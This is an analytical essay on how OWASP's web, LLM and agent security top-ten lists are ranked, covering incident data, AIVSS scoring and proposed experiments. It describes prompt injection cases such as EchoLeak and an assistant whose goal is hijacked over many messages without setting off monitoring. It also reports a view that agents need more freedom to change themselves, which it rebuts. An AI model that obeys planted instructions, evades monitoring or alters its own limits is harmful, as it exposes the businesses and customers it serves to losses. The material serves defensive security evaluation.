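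Developers can use Van der Stock's 2017 rule to judge the agent list for themselves. The shop can ask whether it could deal with each entry without buying anything. Its refund cap (ASI02), separate credentials (ASI03) and 30-day limit on unconfirmed notes (ASI06) take an engineer's time but don't require a new product. The agent list does much better on this test than the A7 draft did.

Outside reviewers are good at catching entries that favour one company, but they may be less likely to notice an omission that suits everyone involved. For example, the shop could avoid most of the ten risks by replacing its agent with a refund form, but people who build or secure agents for a living have little reason to put that option at the top of a list.

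## Whether the lists name the right risks and make software safer

The choice and order of a list's ten risks depend on who writes and reviews it and on how the project weighs opinion against data. OWASP used a different method for each of its current lists. For the 2026 LLM list, it checked practitioners' opinions against a record of incidents for the first time. A ranking based on the incidents alone would have left prompt injection out of the top ten. Even a correct ranking would be of little use if teams that followed it built software that was no safer.

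### How OWASP ranks its three lists

For the 2025 web list, testing companies and other organisations gave OWASP data on more than 2.8 million applications, according to OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). OWASP counts how many applications have a weakness, not how often it appears in each. Counting every instance would make the results depend on the testing method, because a scanner may list 4,000 instances of a flaw that a human tester would report once.

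The order also reflects how easily attackers can exploit each kind of flaw and how much damage it does, both of which OWASP estimates from public vulnerability records. This is presumably why broken access control ranks first although it affects a slightly smaller share of applications on average (3.73%) than cryptographic failures (3.80%), which rank fourth.

OWASP fills eight of the ten places on its list from test data. It can take years before tools can test reliably for a new kind of flaw, so test results mostly reflect the past. For the other two places, OWASP asks practitioners what the data may be missing. The consultancy Kapernikov reports that 221 people answered. Their votes put logging and alerting failures on the list, which OWASP expects will always be underrepresented in test data.

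A list can also be based on vulnerability records instead of a vote. MITRE calculated its 2025 CWE Top 25 from 39,080 records of vulnerabilities published over one year, according to its *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025). Other people can repeat the calculation, but flaws that nobody reports can't affect the ranking.

OWASP relied on expert consensus and review for the agent list. OWASP (2025) promised "data-driven guidance", but the published data seem to be individual cases rather than counts. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real case for six of the ten entries, and none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. Two of the six, EchoLeak and the tampered Amazon extension, apparently harmed no customers. Individual cases are weak evidence for ranking one entry above another.

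| List | Data | Judgement | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web list, 2025 | Tests of more than 2.8 million applications | Survey of 221 practitioners | Eight places from the data, two from the survey |
| LLM list, 2026 | 6,639 classified incidents | Vote by hundreds of practitioners | A quarter for the incidents, three-quarters for the vote |
| Agent list, 2026 | Individual cases used as examples | More than 100 contributors and an expert review board | Consensus |

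Researchers have since begun to count agent failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) sorts 451 records under OWASP's ten entries and allows several entries per record. Every record fits at least one entry, which partly supports OWASP's choice of entries, but the 451 include only records within the agent list's scope, so they can't show what lies outside the list. The researchers also warn that their index is not a severity score or an estimate of real-world risk. One record, for example, is a research demonstration in which an attacker's code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

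The records also vary in content. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, points out that no standard exists for reporting security incidents that involve agents. If one company records which tool an agent called and another records only that "the AI made an error", a researcher can't reliably classify both incidents.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits the LLM and agent lists with turning scattered research into testable categories, but objects that they cover only the most prominent risks, give little detail on how attacks appear in practice and are hard to turn into controls. Cisco is promoting a larger framework of its own. The objection about scope applies to any top ten, and AISVS now partly answers the one about controls.

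### What the 2026 incident data showed

The incidents behind the LLM list came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The security company ReversingLabs reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and used classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to label the 6,639 that contained enough detail. The other 1,075, about 14%, were not used in the ranking. OWASP gave the vote of hundreds of practitioners three times the weight of the incidents so that one noisy year of data could not override their judgement.

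Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describe where the two agreed and where they did not:

| Risk | Practitioners' vote | Incident record | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | High | Close to the vote | 2 | 2 |
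| Excessive agency | High | Close to the vote | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 9 | 7 |

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) reports weak overall agreement, with a kappa of about 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The uncertainty interval includes zero, so the agreement may be no better than chance.

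The same analysis describes the expert ranking as robust because it did not change when the researchers tried four leading models as classifiers and checked the labels against known answers. Mislabelling is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement. But all four models processed the same public reports, so the check can't reveal unreported incidents.

The weights alone don't explain why prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP had simply averaged ranks, a risk that came first in the vote and eleventh in the incidents would score:

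0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

A risk that came second in both would score 2.0 and finish ahead of it. Disclosure of sensitive information would probably have come first under that method. OWASP must have combined the two differently, perhaps by using the size of each risk's lead in the vote. Checking the order therefore requires the underlying scores as well as the weights.

### Whether defended attacks go unreported

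Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP as explaining the low count this way: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". According to Invicti, OWASP calls this a "defense effect".

This is plausible. A jeweller with good locks may have few burglaries, but that is no reason to remove the locks. If OWASP dropped prompt injection from the list and teams stopped defending against it, incidents might rise quickly. A list meant to guide where people put their effort should therefore be based partly on what would happen without that effort, which incident counts don't measure.

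The trouble is that OWASP could defend first place whatever the count was. A high count would show that prompt injection is dangerous, and a low one that teams are working hard against it. Several other explanations also fit a low count, and each predicts something different:

| Why the count might be low | What other data would then show |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attempts | Many blocked attempts in companies' logs, and more successful attacks on agents without defences |
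| Attacks succeed, but companies keep quiet | A larger share of prompt injection in confidential reports, such as insurance claims, than in public ones |
| Classifiers file attacks under their results | More prompt injection once reviewers record cause and result separately |
| Attackers rarely try | Few hostile messages even in unprotected inboxes |

The third row may matter a lot. In EchoLeak, the cause was prompt injection and the result would have been a leak of private data. A classifier that may choose only one label could reasonably choose disclosure, and the incident would then not be counted under prompt injection. Researchers could check how often this happens without much work by labelling both the cause and the result of a few hundred of the 6,639 incidents.

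Decoy inboxes could help researchers tell the other explanations apart. Researchers could publish the addresses of 200 imitation shops, each with an agent that controls only fake money, and give half of the agents the usual defences. Suppose each half receives 10,000 messages, 50 of which contain planted instructions. If 40 of the 50 work against the undefended agents and only two work against the defended ones, the result would support OWASP's explanation. If only one message in 10,000 contains planted instructions, attackers are mostly doing something else. The experiment would miss attackers who choose their targets carefully, so researchers would also need records of attacks that real companies have blocked.

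There is some reason to doubt that defences alone explain the low count, because adaptive attackers have got past many published filters. An explanation that relies on filters working well therefore needs direct evidence. Limits outside the model may instead be keeping attacks that fool the model from becoming incidents, as the shop's refund cap is meant to do.

### What reporting bias does to the other ranks

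Under-reporting is not peculiar to prompt injection. Suppose four risks each cause 1,000 incidents a year, and the chance that an incident becomes public depends only on who notices it. With invented but reasonable rates, the record could look like this:

| Risk | Who notices | Share made public | Incidents in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Customers, and regulators where the law requires a report | 30% | 300 |
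| Misinformation | Customers who receive a wrong answer | 20% | 200 |
| Unbounded consumption | The company, when its bill arrives | 2% | 20 |
| Poisoned data and models | Perhaps nobody | 1% | 10 |

The four risks are equally common, yet disclosure appears in the record 30 times as often as poisoning. A ranking based on this record would therefore mostly reflect how visible each risk is.

OWASP is therefore inconsistent when it explains away the low count for prompt injection but treats the high count for misinformation as a warning. The warning is sensible, since a public record is still evidence that these failures happen. But the count may be high partly because people notice wrong answers and like to tell others about them. By the same reasoning, unbounded consumption, which rose from tenth place to sixth, might belong higher still.

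Public vulnerability databases are also biased because they mainly cover products that many organisations use. A flaw in a popular MCP server may get an entry, but nobody will publish one if the shop forgets to cap its own refund function, even if the mistake costs $126,000 over a weekend. The databases therefore probably underrepresent the mistakes companies make when setting up their own agents, and a checklist could help prevent those mistakes.

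The case for listing excessive agency is stronger because both the vote and the incidents support it. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by OWASP, calls it the risk on which the vote and the incidents agree most clearly. Zenity sells security for agents, and Bargury helped to review the agent list, so he is not neutral. Still, his conclusion that teams should limit what a fooled agent can reach fits the results of the defence tests described earlier.

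Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an agent needs enough freedom to find and repair its own faults, and that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency". He would invest in quick feedback about failures rather than more gates. Feedback would help the shop notice that its agent confuses cents with dollars, but it comes too late to stop a refund that has already been paid. An agent that can repair itself can also change its own limits. The shop can use feedback to improve the agent and still keep the cap outside the agent's control.

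### Scoring each finding with AIVSS

A general ranking doesn't show the shop which of its own flaws to fix first. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. In version 0.8, OWASP starts with the flaw's score under CVSS 4.0, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use for ordinary software. It then adds an uplift, called the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), for what the agent is able to do:

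AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The term 10 − CVSS is the room left on the scale, so the uplift can never push a score above 10. The other inputs come from short tables of choices:

- **Factor sum.** An assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features of the agent: autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, work with other agents and self-modification.
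- **Threat multiplier.** This is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working method exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97.
- **Mitigation factor.** This is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that somebody has tested. The default is 1.00.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant over a long series of messages, until it gives inaccurate answers without setting off any monitoring. The CVSS score is 2.1, which is low, because the attack is difficult and the direct damage is small. OWASP gives the assistant 1 for each of six factors (language, context, unpredictability, opacity, memory and self-modification), 0.5 for autonomy and 0 for the remaining three. The sum is 6.5, so:

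AARS = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high. Most of this score comes from the uplift, and in such cases OWASP advises teams to restrict the agent, for example by shortening its memory, before working on the underlying flaw. Teams would not get this useful advice from a CVSS score alone.

The result depends heavily on judgement, however. Under OWASP's own scoring guide, an agent earns a full point for self-modification if it can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code. The assistant in the example does none of these. OWASP gives it the full point because the conversation changes its goal. Another assessor might give 0.5, the score for an agent that can change only its own prompts or settings:

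AIVSS = 2.1 + (10 − 2.1) × 0.60 × 0.97 = 6.70

The flaw is now rated medium instead of high. OWASP tells teams to act on these bands and ignore small differences within them, so a half-point change in one factor could determine whether anybody fixes the flaw this month.

The choice of mitigation factor matters even more. If the assessor considers the safeguards strong, the score is multiplied by 0.67, so 7.08 falls to 4.7. Even the maximum score of 10 falls to 6.7, so a flaw with strong safeguards can never rank above medium. OWASP calls the value 0.67 provisional and intends to adjust it once organisations report how well their safeguards work. If the payment service enforces the shop's refund cap reliably, the cap might count as strong at either $2,000 or $50,000 a day. The score would then be the same, although the possible loss is 25 times as large with the higher cap.

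OWASP also warns that the steps on the scale are uneven and that teams shouldn't average scores. The formula has a similar weakness, because it adds ten rough ratings as though every half point represented the same amount of risk. An agent's score rises as much when it keeps memories for longer as when it gets broader access to a bank account.

AIVSS also does little to separate OWASP's ten examples. Under CVSS, three are critical, three high, three medium and one low. After the uplift, seven are critical and three are high. A team with results like these would have seven flaws tied for top priority, though a real set of findings should vary more, because the examples assume weak safeguards and mostly capable agents.

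The experts whose opinions inform AIVSS don't agree on one order either. OWASP says it lists the ten core AIVSS risks from most to least severe, based on expert assessment, and it puts manipulation of an agent's goals last. In a December 2025 survey of contributors, the same risk scored slightly below the top risk, access control failure. Goal hijacking is first (ASI01) on the agent list, which OWASP describes as largely based on the AIVSS categories. The average ratings in the survey covered only 31% of the possible range, so the contributors barely distinguished some risks from others. The sixth place of ASI06 is therefore not a good enough reason for a developer to postpone work on it.

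The factors may be more useful to the shop than the score. An engineer who goes through them will ask whether the agent needs lasting memory and whether it can act without approval. If the team uses scores, two people should score each flaw separately and discuss any difference that changes the severity band. The team should also write the possible loss in dollars next to each score.

### Whether explicit requirements change what developers do

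Password storage is a simple test of whether giving developers a security requirement changes their behavior. A program should never store the password itself, only the output of a slow one-way function, so that a thief who copies the database can't easily recover the passwords.

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to build the registration part of a website. They told half of them to store the passwords securely. None of the other ten did. Some of those ten said afterwards that they would have done so for a real company, so the researchers later hired 43 freelance developers for a similar job. The freelancers, too, generally failed to store passwords securely unless asked, and some who tried used outdated methods.

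This is good evidence that a sentence in a specification can matter. The sentence should name a method or a test, because "store passwords securely" still allowed outdated methods. The studies were small, and they concerned a problem that developers can solve by calling a well-known function. No equivalent function exists for a developer told to "resist prompt injection". The results apply better to a requirement such as "the payment service rejects refunds above $200", which any competent programmer can meet once somebody thinks to ask for it.

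A requirement can also be wrong or incomplete. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens et al., 2020) audited three American security standards: the rules for federal tax information, the payment-card standard PCI DSS, and rules for the electric grid. It found 148 security problems that would remain even if an organisation followed each standard exactly.

Experts at organisations that used the standards then assessed 49 of the problems for the researchers. The experts confirmed that 36 existed in their own organisations and considered another 10 plausible elsewhere. Stevens and colleagues also found no clear process for reporting a fault in a standard, although established ones exist for faults in software.

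The audit shows that full compliance can leave serious gaps, but not that compliance is useless. Testing that would require comparing organisations that followed the standards with similar ones that did not. Some compliant organisations may have had far fewer problems than they would have had without the standards.

AISVS has at least one such gap, since v1.0-C9.4.3 has no rule on stolen keys. The shop can guard against others by asking a tester to assume every box is ticked and then try to make the agent lose money. If the tester succeeds, the shop should fix its own requirement and report the gap to OWASP.

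### Twenty years of listed web flaws

The web list's rankings are a poor guide to whether the flaws on it have become rarer. The list would still have ten entries if every flaw became less common. Injection dropped in the 2025 list because misconfiguration and supply-chain failures moved above it, and it still ranks between the same two entries as before.

The categories also change. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) explains that OWASP last removed a category outright in 2017 and has since merged categories to make room for new ones. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a page that other people open, had its own entry until OWASP merged it into injection in 2021. The merger doesn't mean that developers have solved the problem.

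The share of affected applications is a better measure. For broken access control, the average share was 3.81% in the 2021 edition and 3.73% in the 2025 edition, hardly any improvement. The comparison is rough because the category grew from 34 kinds of weakness to 40 and OWASP's contributors tested different applications.

Veracode's customers seem to have done better. The company reported in 2025 that 52% of the applications it scanned passed its check for OWASP Top 10 flaws, up from 32% five years earlier. But companies that pay for repeated scans are probably more careful than most, and OWASP changed the list during those years.

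It is also hard to know how much of any improvement to credit to the list. OWASP suggests that standard login software has reduced authentication failures. Many web frameworks now block common forms of injection by default, so programmers can avoid those flaws without having heard of OWASP. The list may have encouraged the makers of those frameworks to add the protection, but a scan of finished applications can't show whether it did.

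### The missing test for agents

No published study appears to measure the security of agents before and after their developers apply the OWASP agent list or AISVS. Tests of a single defence, such as a gateway, don't show whether a list makes agents safer, because a team may misread the list, skip the hard parts or run out of time.

The design of a related experiment could help test whether the checklists make software safer. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), two AI coding tools each built web applications from the same 100 specifications, once with a fixed block of security requirements based on OWASP's work and once without it. The researcher scanned all 400 applications in the same way. The experiment concerns the security of web applications that agents write, not the security of the agents themselves. But because the specifications are identical,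 a difference between the groups is much easier to attribute to the requirements than it would be in a survey of companies.

In a version for agents, two groups of developers could build the shop's support agent in the same number of hours. Both would receive the refund policy and a general request to make the agent secure, and one would also receive the agent list and the Level 1 and Level 2 requirements from chapter 9 of AISVS. Testers who didn't know which group had built which agent would then attack each one, adapting to its defences, and record how much fake money it lost and how many ordinary refunds it handled correctly.

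If half of the agents in the general group lost more than $2,000 and the lists cut that share to a quarter, a trial with about 55 agents in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller benefit would require many more agents. Paying 110 developers for a week would be expensive for a university, but the companies that sponsor OWASP's work could easily afford it.

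OWASP could collect some evidence sooner. When it released the agent list, it launched an Agentic Adoption Challenge, which offers recognition and certification to organisations that put the list into practice, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues. It could ask each participant to run the same attack test before and after the challenge, and publish all the results, including those of teams that drop out. Volunteers are likely to be keener than the average company, and their models may improve during the challenge. To account for model improvements, each team could keep a copy of its original agent, run it on the new model and attack both versions on the same day.
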